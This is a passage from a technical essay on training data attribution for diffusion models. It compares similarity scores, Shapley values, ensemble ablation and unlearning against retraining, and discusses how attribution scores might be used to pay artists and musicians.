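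Gradient similarity has the strongest evidence of a real effect. Its mean has an LDS of 19.4% on diversity, and the removal test partly supports this. Removing the top 20% of brands in its ranking lowered diversity by 3.6%, while removing the bottom 20% raised it by 6.7%. SurrogateSHAP's ranking separated the brands no better at that level, with a fall of 0.6% and a rise of 7.5%. But gradient similarity didn't separate the brands at 10%, where removing either the top or the bottom lowered diversity by about 6%. The result also didn't carry over to celebrity faces, where the same score had a negative LDS for diversity in Lin and colleagues' published version.

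### Interactions and retraining noise

The calculation above assumes that contributions add up, but they often don't. Lu and colleagues fitted several kinds of model, including a linear model and trees, to the quality metrics that SurrogateSHAP had computed for its subsets, and measured the squared error on held-out subsets. The linear model gives every contributor one fixed effect, while the trees allow the effect to depend on which other contributors are in the subset.

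| Metric | Squared error, linear model | Squared error, boosted trees | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception Score | 0.517 | 0.114 | 78% |
| FID | 595.4 | 139.9 | 77% |
| Aesthetic score | 0.236 | 0.085 | 64% |
| Diversity | 0.0010 | 0.0006 | 40% |
| LPIPS | 0.0014 | 0.0011 | 21% |

These reductions probably exaggerate the problem for the LDS. SurrogateSHAP samples many very small and very large subsets, and a metric such as FID improves much more from adding a second class than from adding a twentieth. A linear model can't fit that curve, but the LDS compares only subsets of equal size, so the curvature affects it less.

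Interactions among subsets of equal size can still make the LDS useless, even for exact Shapley values. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, give an example with four groups of data, which we can picture as two suppliers of portraits and two of landscapes. Let the metric be 1 if the model has seen both subjects and 0 otherwise. By symmetry, every supplier has a Shapley value of 1/4, so every pair has a predicted total of 1/2. But four of the six possible pairs score 1, and the two that cover only one subject score 0. The LDS is undefined because all the predictions are the same.

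The loss can be large. On reasoning problems with eight groups of training data, Heidari and colleagues fitted a nonlinear model to the results for different subsets. Its direct predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the results of retraining. When they reduced the model to one Shapley value per group and added up the values, the correlation fell to 0.39. SurrogateSHAP's 39.0% for the painters may likewise understate how well its trees predict the aesthetic score.

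Retraining noise is the other limit. When Lu and colleagues retrained on the same subsets with new random seeds, the metric typically changed by 5% of its range for the labellers, 8% for the painters and 12% for the brands. The subsets vary in size, which widens the range, so noise must be a larger share of the differences between subsets of equal size.

Vary and colleagues show what such noise does to a correlation. Let $\lambda$ be the variance due to random seeds divided by the variance due to the choice of subset, and let $R$ be the number of models trained on each subset. The expected correlation is

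$$\rho_R=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation without noise. For single test pictures and a small image classifier, they measured a $\lambda$ of 3.43. One training run per subset would then show only 48% of the true correlation, and five runs 77%. A metric computed on thousands of generated pictures is probably less noisy. In any case, the noise pulls the expected correlation towards zero and never across it, so it can't systematically turn a good score into one with a negative LDS.

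SurrogateSHAP's results limit how much interactions and noise together could be weakening the measured correlations. Its LDS of 79.7% on Inception Score corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.81, so sums of fixed scores can reach at least that correlation on these retrained models. With a perfectly additive, noiseless metric, the correlation for CLIP's mean would be at most 1/0.81 times as large, or about −27% instead of −21.5%. (This calculation isn't in either paper.) The random spread of 23% would shrink in the same proportion, to no less than about 19%, which is the typical size of the six similarity scores.

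The limit is looser for the painters because SurrogateSHAP's correlation is only about 0.41, but even there CLIP's mean could rise from 5.6% to at most about 14%. Interactions and noise may well explain why no method gets near 100%, but CLIP's ranking would still be poor without them.

### An aesthetic score built on CLIP

CLIP similarity does poorly for the painters here too, although the aesthetic score is a linear function of CLIP embeddings. The aesthetic predictor scores an image with embedding $h$ as $w\cdot h+b$, where the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ are fixed, while CLIP similarity compares $h$ with roughly the direction of the generated paintings' average embedding, $\bar h$.

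In a two-dimensional example, let $\bar h$ be (1, 0) and $w$ be (0, 1). An artist at (0.9, −0.44) has a cosine of 0.9 with the output and an aesthetic score of −0.44, leaving out the constant. An artist at (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of 0.6 and an aesthetic score of 0.8. CLIP similarity ranks the first artist higher, even though the second has the higher aesthetic score.

The obvious remedy is to use $w$ directly and rank artists by the mean aesthetic score of their own paintings. This worked fairly well in the 2025 study, with an LDS of 24.9%, but here its LDS is only 6.9%, hardly better than CLIP's mean. Its LDS is 14.8% with a quarter of the artists and 3.3% with three quarters. The two studies fine-tune the model and compute the metric differently, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

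The removal test suggests the same thing. Removing the 20% of artists with the most attractive paintings lowered the model's mean aesthetic score by 2.4%, and so did removing the 20% with the least attractive ones. When artists were ranked by pixel similarity, removing the top and bottom 20% lowered the score by 3.3% and 2.2%. With SurrogateSHAP's ranking, removing the top 20% lowered the score by 7.7%, and removing the bottom 20% raised it by 3.6%.

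So some artists raise the score and others lower it, but you can't tell which from their paintings. One possible reason is that Stable Diffusion had already learned a lot about painting before this fine-tuning. An artist with beautiful paintings adds little if the model could already paint that way, while an artist with plainer ones might still correct a fault in its output.

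## Removing training images without retraining

Measuring the leave-one-out effect of every image in a collection of 50,000 would normally require training 50,001 models, one on the full collection and one without each image. Dai and Gifford make the same comparisons with about two dozen networks in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (2026). They find that once the training set is large enough, leaving out any one image, person or artist often changes a generated picture very little.

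### An ensemble with removable parts

In ordinary training, every image affects every parameter, so nobody can cleanly take one image out afterwards. Dai and Gifford instead train several separate diffusion networks on different parts of the data and average their predictions of the noise:

$$\epsilon_M(x_t)=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\epsilon_{\theta_i}(x_t).$$

$M$ is the set of networks that are switched on. The method removes a training image by switching off every network that trained on it, a step called ablation. The remaining networks then generate the picture again from the same starting noise.

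This works only if switching off those networks doesn't remove other images too. Each image therefore goes to its own combination of networks, and all the combinations are the same size. With four networks and two networks per image, there is room for six images:

| Network | Training images |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | A, D, E |
| 3 | B, D, F |
| 4 | C, E, F |

Switching off networks 1 and 2 removes A. Networks 3 and 4 were trained without A, but between them they were trained on all five of the other images. The number of combinations grows quickly as networks are added, so 22 networks, with each image used to train 11 of them, can handle 705,432 images. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), an earlier version of the work, used 22 networks for most of its ensembles and 24 for the rest.

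In *When AI art has no author*, MIT's announcement of the study, Gordon (2026) quotes Gifford as calling this the first exact method for deleting data efficiently on a large scale. The removal is exact in that the remaining networks were never trained on the image, but it can also change the share of active networks that were trained on other images. In the example, removing A switches off half of the ensemble, leaving F in both remaining networks and B, C, D and E in only one each. With 22 networks and 50,000 images assigned to combinations at random, removing one image would leave about nine others in just one of the 11 remaining networks.

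Removing a training image with this method also removes half the networks, so the generated picture can change for reasons that have little to do with that image. This makes the method a conservative test of whether an image was unnecessary, because the picture has to survive the loss of those networks too. It is less suitable for deciding which of two images mattered more.

The ensembles generate pictures of roughly the same quality as single models trained on the same data. Their FID rarely differs from the single model's by much more than a factor of two. They do worse on small training sets, where their pictures are often blurry, and better on large ones.

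### Attribution decay

For each generated picture $\hat x$, Dai and Gifford compute every picture $\hat x_{-i}$ that the ensemble would have generated without one unit of data. A unit is a single image, all the images of one person, or all the works of one artist. The counterfactual radius is the largest change that any of these removals causes:

$$r(\hat x)=\max_i\, d(\hat x,\hat x_{-i}).$$

If the radius is small, no single unit was necessary for the picture. The distance $d$ is measured between pixels and between embeddings from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and the analysis is repeated with LPIPS and DINOv2.

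They trained 24 ensembles on 256 to 162,770 images from seven public collections, which include handwritten digits, clothes, faces and paintings. The average radius falls as the training set grows, a pattern they call attribution decay. The decay roughly follows a power law, $r\approx aN^{-b}$, where $N$ is the number of training images and $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. The law accounts for 85% of the variation between ensembles when distance is measured in pixels, but only 59% when it is measured with OpenCLIP. A larger training set usually has more units to remove, and the extra chances of finding one that matters would by themselves make the radius larger.

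The radius fell as the training set grew, even when Dai and Gifford removed the same share of the data each time. They divided the handwritten digits into 96 units whatever the size of the training set, so removing a unit took out about three images from a set of 256 and about 85 from a set of 8,192. Removing the 85 images had less effect than removing the three, so the decay isn't explained just by one image being a smaller share of a larger collection.

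Training time doesn't explain the decay either. Training usually repeats each image more often when the collection is small, but the radius also fell in face collections of 10,627 and 162,770 images when every image was used the same number of times. The decay also appeared in models that generate images from text prompts or class labels.

The evidence is better for people than for artists. Six ensembles treat each person as a unit, and all six trained on the same collection of celebrity photographs. Only two treat each artist as a unit. One trained on 1,336 portraits from art museums and the other on 50,000 works in many styles, so their training sets differ in subject as well as size. Their radii differ by far too much to be chance variation among pictures, but we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the size of the training set.

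A radius of exactly zero is rare. To make it possible, Dai and Gifford trained an ensemble on digits whose pixels were either black or white. Of 3,731 generated digits, 14 stayed identical, pixel for pixel, no matter which unit was removed. According to the 2024 version, this ensemble had an unusual design in which each network saw only about a tenth of the data. Removing a unit of about 316 digits therefore switched off 2 of the 20 networks instead of half, which made an identical result easier to get.

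### How often the closest image is the wrong answer

If no single image matters much, the training image that looks most like a generated picture usually isn't needed to generate it. Dai and Gifford measure this with a false attribution rate. They attribute each picture to the closest training image, remove that image's unit, and generate the picture again. If the new picture is still closest to the removed unit, they count the attribution as false, because the model produced the resemblance without being trained on that unit.

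Removing any unit disturbs the picture a little, and this alone changes some attributions. Removing a random unit instead gives a baseline to correct for this. If $p_1$ is the share of attributions that stay the same when the attributed unit (the closest one) is removed, and $p_2$ the share that stay the same when a random unit is removed, the false attribution rate is $p_1/p_2$. For example, if 60 of 100 attributions stay the same in the first case and 80 of 100 in the second, the rate is 75%. A rate of 100% means that removing the closest unit changes the attribution no more often than removing a random one.

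The rate rises with the size of the training set for all four similarity measures. Dai and Gifford also trained long series of ensembles on digits and on clothes, generating 1,024 pictures for each ensemble. The rate rose almost without interruption in both series, though at different speeds. Paul Melcher, in the trade publication Kaptur's *can ai images be traced back to their sources*, describes the rate as rising towards 100% and says the closest match is almost never the cause in models trained on tens of thousands of images.

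In one example, an ensemble trained on 1,336 artworks generated a picture whose closest match was *Man in Prayer*, a fifteenth-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Removing all of Campin's work changed the picture considerably. In another, an ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks generated a picture whose closest match was a view of Castel Gandolfo by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's work left the picture largely unchanged.

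The false attribution rate doesn't directly measure whether the closest image is the one whose removal matters most. An attribution can pass the test even if another image mattered more. It can also fail when the image did matter. For example, if removing a seascape turns the generated sky from red to grey, the seascape may still be the closest match, in which case the test counts the attribution as false.

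In the 2024 version, Dai and Gifford made a more direct comparison. For each generated image, they ranked the training images by how much removing each one changed it, and checked where the closest training image ranked. In small collections, removing the closest image tended to cause one of the larger changes. As the collections grew, its rank became closer to random, even when the training set contained an image very similar to the generated one.

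In that version, which had 384 training images, the eight images closest to a picture included at least one of the eight whose removal changed it most for 272 of 1,024 pictures. Chance alone would give about 159. When the second list came from a fast approximation, which uses derivatives to estimate the effect of switching networks off, the two lists overlapped for 838 pictures. Anyone judging by appearance would therefore probably have preferred the approximate list to the one from actual removal, which it was meant to estimate.

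### Why larger collections might need each image less

Dai and Gifford conjecture that attribution decays because the features that matter to a model are spread redundantly over its training data. A large collection has many images of beaches, and the model could learn what a beach looks like from any of them, so no single image is necessary. Exact duplicates are the extreme case of this redundancy.

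The experiment with 96 units fits this explanation, and so does a result from ordinary models. When Wang and colleagues retrained a text-to-image model on MS-COCO, leaving out 4,000 random photographs raised the loss on a generated picture no more than leaving out 500 did. The remaining photographs apparently made up for the missing ones.

People usually remove near-duplicates from a training set to prevent copying. If the conjecture is right, this should also make the remaining images easier to credit. Decay should also appear in other kinds of model, since the redundancy is in the data. Dai and Gifford don't test either prediction.

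### Could the ensemble itself hide an image's influence?

Each training image is used to train only about half of the networks in an ensemble, so averaging the networks' predictions dilutes its influence. If only 11 of 22 networks have memorised a face, the average prediction moves partly towards that face. With a single model that had memorised the face, there would be no other predictions to weaken this effect.

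To check this, Dai and Gifford retrained single models on two sets of digits, one of 256 and one of 1,024, leaving out each digit in turn. This took 1,282 models. The radius was again smaller for the larger set, so the decay isn't an artefact of ensembles. But the check covers only a fourfold increase in training set size, with very simple pictures, and can't show that ensembles and single models have the same radius at 100,000 images.

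The 2024 version also compares the two kinds of removal on sets of 384 images. The retrained models had the same initial parameters and training order, with a black image in place of the missing one. The eight images whose absence mattered most overlapped with the eight most visually similar images for 283 of 1,024 pictures with retraining and 272 with ablation. The two methods therefore agree with visual similarity about equally often, but this doesn't establish that they identify the same images.

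Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence from large single models in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*. They removed a random 40% of the training data, retrained from scratch, and generated pictures from the same starting noise. In the examples they show, the new pictures look strikingly like the old ones, so most of the removed images were probably not individually necessary. However, a random removal could still miss the few images that a particular picture depends on.

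### No single image, but all of them together

Gordon writes that for models trained on large datasets, "The connection itself has disappeared." The experiments don't support a claim that strong. If a candidate wins an election by 1,000 votes, removing any one vote wouldn't change the result, but it would be odd to conclude that the votes had nothing to do with it.

Dai told Gordon that if removing each piece of data in turn changes nothing, it doesn't make much sense to attribute the picture to any one of them. That is a reasonable use of "attribute", but it assumes that influence is measured by leave-one-out. A Shapley value could still divide credit among images that can replace one another.

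Dai and Gifford limit their claim accordingly, accepting that methods for groups of images can be useful and pointing out that one could always attribute every picture to the whole training set. They leave open how large a group has to be for its removal to matter. Their results suggest it has to be larger than one artist's work, at least in collections like theirs.

This also explains how attribution methods can do well in removal tests that take out 1,000 images at once, even if none of those images is necessary on its own.

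### Memorised pictures and much larger models

Models trained on about a billion images still sometimes reproduce a training image almost exactly. Dai and Gifford cite an estimate that this happens in about one in a million generated pictures, and acknowledge that such pictures may be attributable.

Even then, leave-one-out may fail to identify the source. Melcher points out that ablation removes one file, while a famous work remains in reproductions, crops and descriptions elsewhere in the collection. A generator could produce a recognisable copy of a photograph that appears 200 times in its training data, yet the radius would be close to zero if each file counted as a unit. Testing the photograph's influence properly would require grouping all 200 files first, and a similarity search is a sensible way to find them.

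The largest training set in the study has 162,770 images, roughly a six-thousandth of what some commercial models use. In the 2024 version, Dai and Gifford extended their trend to 100 million images and predicted a radius of about 7, measured as pixel distance on 256 by 256 pictures. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is a typical difference of 1.6% per value, which few people would notice. But the prediction is for a training set about 600 times the size of their largest, and the results on digits and clothes show that the speed of decay depends on what the pictures contain.

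The total number of images may also be the wrong quantity to extrapolate from. A billion images might include millions of photos of beaches and only a dozen of a rare beetle. If redundancy causes the decay, a beetle photo could remain attributable no matter how many beach photos the company adds.

### Unlearning one generated picture

An ensemble has to be built for ablation from the start, so the method can't remove an image from a model that already exists. Unlearning can, approximately. It trains a finished model a little further so that it behaves as if it had never seen something. Unlearning every training image separately would take too long, so Wang and colleagues unlearn the generated picture instead, as in the teacher for Fast Data Attribution. One step of their method changes the parameters to

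$$\theta'=\theta+\frac{\alpha}{N}F^{-1}\hat g,$$

where $\hat g$ is the gradient of the loss on the generated picture, $\alpha$ sets the size of the step, and $F$ is the Fisher information, which again takes the place of the Hessian. The step makes the model worse at the generated picture but avoids directions that matter a great deal to the training data. If the step is small, the score of training image $j$, which is the rise in its loss, is about

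$$\frac{\alpha}{N}\,g_j^{\top}F^{-1}\hat g.$$

Apart from the constant, this is the influence function with $F$ in place of $H$. Swapping the training image and the generated image doesn't change it, so unlearning the generated image can replace unlearning a training image. The two methods may disagree when unlearning takes many steps or large ones.

The method needs the correction by $F$. Removing 500 images chosen without the correction and retraining raised the loss on the picture by 0.0035, the same as removing random images. With the correction, the loss rose by 0.0056.

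In the same test, removing the 500 images with the most similar pixels raised the loss by 3.6, hardly more than chance. Removing the 500 images ranked highest by TRAK, averaged over 20 models, raised it by 5.2, more than with CLIP or DINO. With 4,000 images removed, DINO's choices raised the loss by 8.1 and TRAK's by 7.1. So DINO seems to be better at finding a broad region of relevant images than at picking out the most important few. DINOv2, its successor, did worse than DINO at both removal sizes.

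### MUCS

MUCS, a method from Serrà and colleagues, also unlearns the generated picture, but keeps training on the ordinary data at the same time so that the model doesn't forget everything else. It stops once the loss on the generated picture reaches 95% of an untrained network's loss, so the amount of unlearning adapts to each picture.

If $L_j$ is the loss on training image $j$ before unlearning and $L'_j$ the loss afterwards, the score is the average over 100 noise draws of

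$$\frac{L'_j-L_j}{L'_j+L_j}.$$

A rise in loss from 0.1 to 0.2 scores 0.33, while a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 scores only 0.09, so images the model already fitted badly don't dominate the ranking. Both losses use the same noise, and so do all the training images. Using different noise lowered the method's results on MS-COCO by 19%, more than any other change Serrà and colleagues tried.

Their removal test works like the one for TID and TIDE, so 0.5 again means no more change than after a random removal.

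| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MS-COCO | Minutes per picture, MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.3 |
| DINO | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.2 |
| D-TRAK | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 101 |
| DAS | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 114 |
| Unlearning by Wang and colleagues | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 88 |
| MUCS | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 57 |

CLIP performs much worse than MUCS on the first two collections but nearly as well on MS-COCO, where it also matches D-TRAK and DAS with a tiny fraction of the computation. When the change in the pictures is measured by CLIP similarity, CLIP beats MUCS on MS-COCO by 0.76 to 0.72, though that measure may favour CLIP.

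The near-chance results for Wang and colleagues' method are surprising because it did best on the loss in their own test. In this version, it tended to choose the same training images for every picture. The lists for two different pictures shared 26% to 40% of their images, compared with 2% for random lists. Serrà and colleagues tuned its settings only on CIFAR-10, with a model that takes no prompts, whereas the original changes only the layers that connect the prompt to the image. The method may therefore have been at a disadvantage on all three collections.

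MUCS and the similarity scores identify partly different images. Combining the MUCS ranking with rankings by CLIP, DINO and prompt similarity raised the score from 0.76 for MUCS alone to 0.80 on MS-COCO, but lowered it from 0.90 to 0.71 on CIFAR-10. Retraining was needed to find out whether adding the similarity rankings helped or hurt.

### Unlearning whole groups

*GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) unlearns groups of training images rather than the generated picture. For each class or style, it makes a copy of the model and unlearns that group from the copy. The group's score is the difference between how well the full model and the copy explain a given picture, measured by the ELBO, a lower bound on the log-probability that a model assigns to the picture.

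For models without prompts, the copy learns to turn a noisy version of a forgotten image into the ten nearest images from the other groups, weighted as the optimal denoiser would weight them if restricted to those ten. For Stable Diffusion, Murata and colleagues replace the words in the prompt that describe the forgotten style with words for another style. For example, "energetic" and "dynamic forms" might become "sketchy" and "soft shading". They then train the copy to respond to the old prompt as the full model responds to the new one.

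Two tests compared the scores with the results of retraining models with one group of training images left out. The first used the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The second used Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on 60 artistic styles, with 400 images each, and scored 16 of the styles. The table gives the percentage of generated images for which each method ranked the same group first as retraining did.

| Method | CIFAR-10 classes | Artistic styles |
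|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 10 | 6 |
| TRAK | 11.8 | |
| D-TRAK | 60.9 | |
| CLIP, mean | 66.2 | 33.8 |
| DAS | 71.6 | |
| Unlearning by Wang and colleagues | | 4.7 |
| GUDA | 72.7 | 45.6 |

CLIP does much better here than in the tests on contributors. The groups are large and mostly easy to tell apart, and the question is about a single picture, so the group that resembles it is often the one the model depends on to generate it. GUDA still clearly beats CLIP on styles. On CIFAR-10, its lead over DAS is about one percentage point, which could easily be chance. TRAK's poor result may be partly due to using only ten noise levels, which also hurt it badly in Zheng and colleagues' tests. Wang and colleagues' method scored only 20 of the 400 images in each style, because scoring them all would have taken months.

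The retraining results are uncertain because they depend partly on the measure used. Murata and colleagues also estimated the probability of each CIFAR-10 picture more directly. Although both measures came from the same retrained models, they put the same class first for only 68% of pictures. CLIP's 66% is therefore close to the agreement between two reasonable versions of the ground truth. By the more direct measure, GUDA put the right class first for 64.5% of pictures and CLIP for 58.8%. But CLIP was slightly better at ranking all ten classes, with a rank correlation of 0.20 to GUDA's 0.19.

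## Using similarity scores to credit and pay contributors

Whether a score is accurate enough to base payments on depends on what the payments are for. A company might pay artists because a generated picture resembles their work, because their work influenced the picture, or because their work improved the model.

Artists can check resemblance themselves with a public encoder, which is an advantage of basing payment on it. Viewers also judge by resemblance, and copyright disputes depend partly on it. A picture that looks like an illustrator's work can lose her a commission even if the model would have produced the same picture without training on it. If payments are meant to compensate for lost sales, she has a claim to one whether or not her work influenced the model.

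The argument for paying by influence is that artists supplied data, and the company should pay for the data's effect on the generated image. A painting finished after training ended had no effect, however closely the image resembles it. But the effect of removing any one training image shrinks as the training set grows, which is called attribution decay, so a leave-one-out scheme would pay almost nobody. A Shapley value could still divide the credit, using as its metric the probability that a model trained on a given subset of the data generates the same picture.

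Paying for contribution to quality makes sense because customers mostly pay for access to a good model. A company buying data would also pay more for images that fill a gap than for another beach photo when it already has thousands. But an artist could then see her style throughout the output and earn nothing, because the model had already learned it from other people's images.

### A thousand dollars for three artists

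In this invented example, a company has $1,000 to divide among three artists. Nadia supplied 40 paintings of harbours, which customers request most. Piet supplied 200 paintings of all kinds, including many harbours and one painting that nearly matches a popular generated image. Ruth supplied 10 portraits unlike anything else in the collection.

The company uses diversity as the quality metric for its Shapley values. Ruth's portraits always add 5 points. Nadia's paintings would add 4 on their own and Piet's would add 5, but together they add only 5, because Piet's harbours cover everything Nadia's do. Nadia therefore adds 4 points if she is added before Piet and none if she is added after him, which averages 2. Piet adds 5 if he is added before Nadia and 1 if he is added after her, which averages 3.

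| Rule | Nadia | Piet | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean similarity | 0.80: $400 | 0.70: $350 | 0.50: $250 |
| Maximum similarity | 0.84: $350 | 0.96: $400 | 0.60: $250 |
| Shapley value for diversity | 2: $200 | 3: $300 | 5: $500 |
| Equal shares per artist | $333 | $333 | $333 |
| Equal shares per image | $160 | $800 | $40 |

Switching from mean similarity to the Shapley value doubles Ruth's pay and halves Nadia's. Nadia could object that customers want harbours and get pictures like hers. Ruth could answer that the company already has harbours from Piet, while nobody else supplies what she does. More accurate scores wouldn't settle this, because Nadia and Ruth disagree about what the company should pay for.

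The similarity payments also depend on which score counts as zero. Unrelated pictures often have a positive CLIP cosine, so the company might subtract a baseline from each mean. If it sets that baseline at 0.4, the scores become 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and the payments become $500, $375 and $125, which halves Ruth's pay.

### Schemes for images

The software company Chroma launched an early attribution tool, Stable Attribution, in February 2023. Chroma's *Anton Teaches Packy AI Ep. 6* (2023) describes it as identifying the training images that "most contributed" to a picture from Stable Diffusion. FlowingData's *Sources and attribution for AI generated images* (2023) says the tool looks for the most similar images in the training data. These are different claims, and retraining experiments show that a training image's similarity to a picture can be a poor measure of its contribution.

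Balan (2023) proposed a fuller scheme, DECORAIT. Artists record in a shared, decentralised index whether they allow training on their work, and the index identifies each image by a fingerprint computed from its content. A similarity score then matches generated pictures to training images, and a formula divides the reward among the creators of the training images "most correlated" with the result. The phrase "most correlated" fairly describes what a similarity score finds.

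Bria, an Israeli company that trains image generators on licensed pictures, uses similarity for attribution. Bria's *Attribution Technology* describes a database that holds a vector for every training image. Whenever a customer generates a picture, the system searches for training images with similar composition, style, objects, texture, background and foreground. The search adds less than 50 milliseconds. The system then stores a list of weights that nobody can turn back into the picture. Bria's patent *Attributing generated visual content to training examples* (Adato, Achituv and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes comparing properties of the generated picture with those of the training images and updating a record for each credited source.

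Bria divides the money by scoring training images on their relevance to the main concepts in the picture. Images above a threshold earn a share, up to a maximum number. More images share the revenue for a common theme than for a rare one. This is sensible because it keeps the company from paying in full for every near-duplicate, and it resembles how the Shapley value splits credit between copies. Digiday reports that Bria divides revenue equally between itself and the data owners and creators.

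Bria's *Licensed training catalog* mentions more than 30 data partners and describes the scores as measuring how strongly each work shaped the output. However, the method Bria describes measures resemblance rather than influence, and Bria's descriptions include no test against retraining. They list consistency as a strength because identical outputs always produce identical attributions, but a method can be consistent and still credit the wrong works.

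### Schemes for music

Nearly all the evidence on similarity scores discussed so far comes from images, but some of the most detailed payment rules are for music. STIM represents songwriters and music publishers in Sweden. Its *License for AI services* requires AI companies to use an approved attribution provider, which analyses the generated music and reports which recordings influenced it and by how much.

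STIM divides the money for training equally among the licensed works. It plans to divide the money for generated music by attribution or, where attribution isn't reliable, by how the AI service used the works in its training data. STIM calls attribution "relatively new and untested", and at first it requires monthly analyses from its licensees so that it can evaluate the technology. This is more cautious than Bria's approach, because the contract provides for cases where attribution doesn't work.

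Music Business Worldwide's *Sweden's STIM has launched the world's first AI license* reports that STIM requires "neutral, third-party attribution technology" and prefers a provider called Sureel. Kuhn and Aykut (2026), in *Output-based attribution for content, including musical content, generated by an artificial intelligence*, a patent held by Sureel, describe one way to do it:

1. Cut the generated song into segments, such as verses and choruses, or into separate instruments.
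2. Compute an embedding for each segment.
3. Measure its distance from the embeddings of segments of the training songs. Cosine similarity is one of the measures they list.
4. Convert the distances into a share for each creator, and start the payments.

In one example, a generated song that blatantly copies a training song might be attributed 95% to that song throughout. This is the easiest case to attribute, since a listener could probably name the copied song.

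Sureel's product may use more than similarity. *Sweden's STIM built an ecosystem for training AI models on copyrighted music* describes technology that developers integrate with a model during training, when the technology learns a vector for estimating each work's percentage of influence. On an undated preview copy of its website, Sureel describes its image system as "tuned to best match human perception" and claims to calculate each artist's influence precisely. Tuning a score to match perception should improve it as a measure of resemblance but could easily make it a worse measure of influence.

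The provider also may not be neutral. Warner Music Group announced in June 2026 that it had agreed to buy Sureel. 陳 (2026), in *華納音樂買下Sureel，強化AI時代音樂版權追蹤*, reports that Sureel will continue to operate as an independent platform. In July, Sureel AI and Symphonic Distribution announced a partnership that lets Symphonic's artists and labels opt in to AI revenue. But if a record company owns the firm that calculates everyone's shares, the other rights holders have good reason to ask for published tests.

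### Errors that average out and errors that don't

The law firm Venable (2026) argues that attribution for music needs only to be "fit-for-purpose". Collective licensing and performance royalties already rely on samples, proxies, reporting thresholds and negotiated rules, and musicians accept the results. If perfect attribution were required, musicians could well get nothing.

Unlike sampling error, a bias in similarity scores doesn't shrink with more data. If a royalty society checks a random tenth of radio broadcasts, its estimate for a song may be too high one month and too low the next, but it is right on average. If payments based on CLIP similarity are too high for artists who paint typical subjects, scoring another million pictures will overpay them by the same percentage. The society is also estimating a true number of radio plays, whereas people disagree about what influence means.

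A European Parliament briefing (2025) is much less optimistic than Venable. It concludes that current models provide no reliable way to quantify or trace the influence of training examples on an output.

Venable's argument works best for schemes that openly pay for resemblance. The parties to a licence can agree to divide money by cosine similarity, just as they could divide it by number of images, without proving causation. Paying by similarity becomes a problem when the company tells artists that the score measures their influence, because that is a causal claim.

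### How contributors could game the scores

Once money depends on a score, people will try to raise it. Suppose Piet opens a second account under another name and uploads copies of all 200 paintings. If the company doesn't notice, his combined pay changes as follows:

| Rule | Piet with one account | Piet with two accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean similarity | $350 | $519 |
| Maximum similarity | $400 | $571 |
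| Shapley value for diversity | $300 | $367 |
| Equal shares per artist | $333 | $500 |
| Equal shares per image | $800 | $889 |

The mean and the maximum give the new account a full score. The Shapley value is less affected, because the two accounts mostly split the same credit. But Piet is now more likely to have an account arrive before Nadia, so her value falls from 2 points to 1.33. She loses $67 because of paintings that added nothing to the model.

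If similarity were summed over images, contributors would gain nothing by splitting a collection between accounts, since the parts add up to the same total. But they would be paid for every extra copy of an image. Merging accounts can also pay off under equal shares per image, because a large agency might negotiate a better rate for everyone it represents. If each account is scored by its maximum similarity, however, a weak portfolio gains nothing from joining a strong one as a single account.

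Limiting the number of paid works can make near-copies more profitable. Suppose a scheme pays the ten closest images equally. A photographer with the closest image earns 10% of the money, but if she uploads nine slightly different crops that are all closer than anyone else's work, she earns 100%. Grouping near-duplicates before applying the limit would prevent this. Bria states that catalogue growth doesn't reduce creators' pay, but under its own rule, more images on a theme means more people share that theme's revenue. Its statement can be true only if the new images match different outputs.

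Contributors could also imitate the model by looking at which generated pictures are popular, painting similar ones and submitting them for the next version. Similarity scores would reward this, even though the model could already make such pictures. With a public encoder such as CLIP, a contributor might even make imperceptible changes to an image's pixels to move its embedding closer to that of a typical output. A secret encoder makes this harder, but it also prevents honest artists from checking their scores.

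Dai and Gifford point out that a company could generate pictures repeatedly until it gets one with a small counterfactual radius. This would reduce the company's bill if it paid contributors only for traceable influence. A company that pays them a fixed share of revenue has less reason to do this, since the total stays the same however the company divides it.

### Shapley values, flat shares and watermarks

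Shapley values predicted the effect of removing contributors much better than similarity scores did, but they are harder to use for payments than the example suggests. They take a lot of computation, and each new version of the generator requires new values.

SurrogateSHAP avoids retraining by assuming that a model trained on a subset responds to that subset's prompts almost as the full model does. Lu and colleagues prove that if the outputs differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in the features that the metric uses, and the metric changes by at most $L$ per unit of difference, then

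$$|F_{\text{retrained}}-F_{\text{estimated}}|\le L\varepsilon.$$

The bound is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is small, which matters for payments. Suppose the model learned to paint water from Nadia's images and uses that skill for pictures in Piet's style. SurrogateSHAP simulates her absence by leaving out the prompts that name her. The pictures for Piet's prompts still have good water, so she gets no credit for it. The method also needs tags that link prompts to contributors, which many web images don't have.

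The choice of metric can matter more than any estimation error. Suppose the company switches from diversity to an aesthetic score, and the Shapley values become 6 for Nadia, 6 for Piet and −2 for Ruth, because most people dislike stark portraits. If payments followed these values directly, Ruth would owe the company $200. If the company instead sets her value to zero and rescales the others, Nadia and Piet get $500 each, and Ruth, who earned $500 under the diversity metric, gets nothing. A predictor of average taste will tend to penalise minority styles, even if some customers value them highly.

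The company could combine the two metrics. With equal weights, the values average 4, 4.5 and 1.5, so Nadia gets $400, Piet $450 and Ruth $150. But there is no scientific way to choose the weights, and each artist would want different ones.

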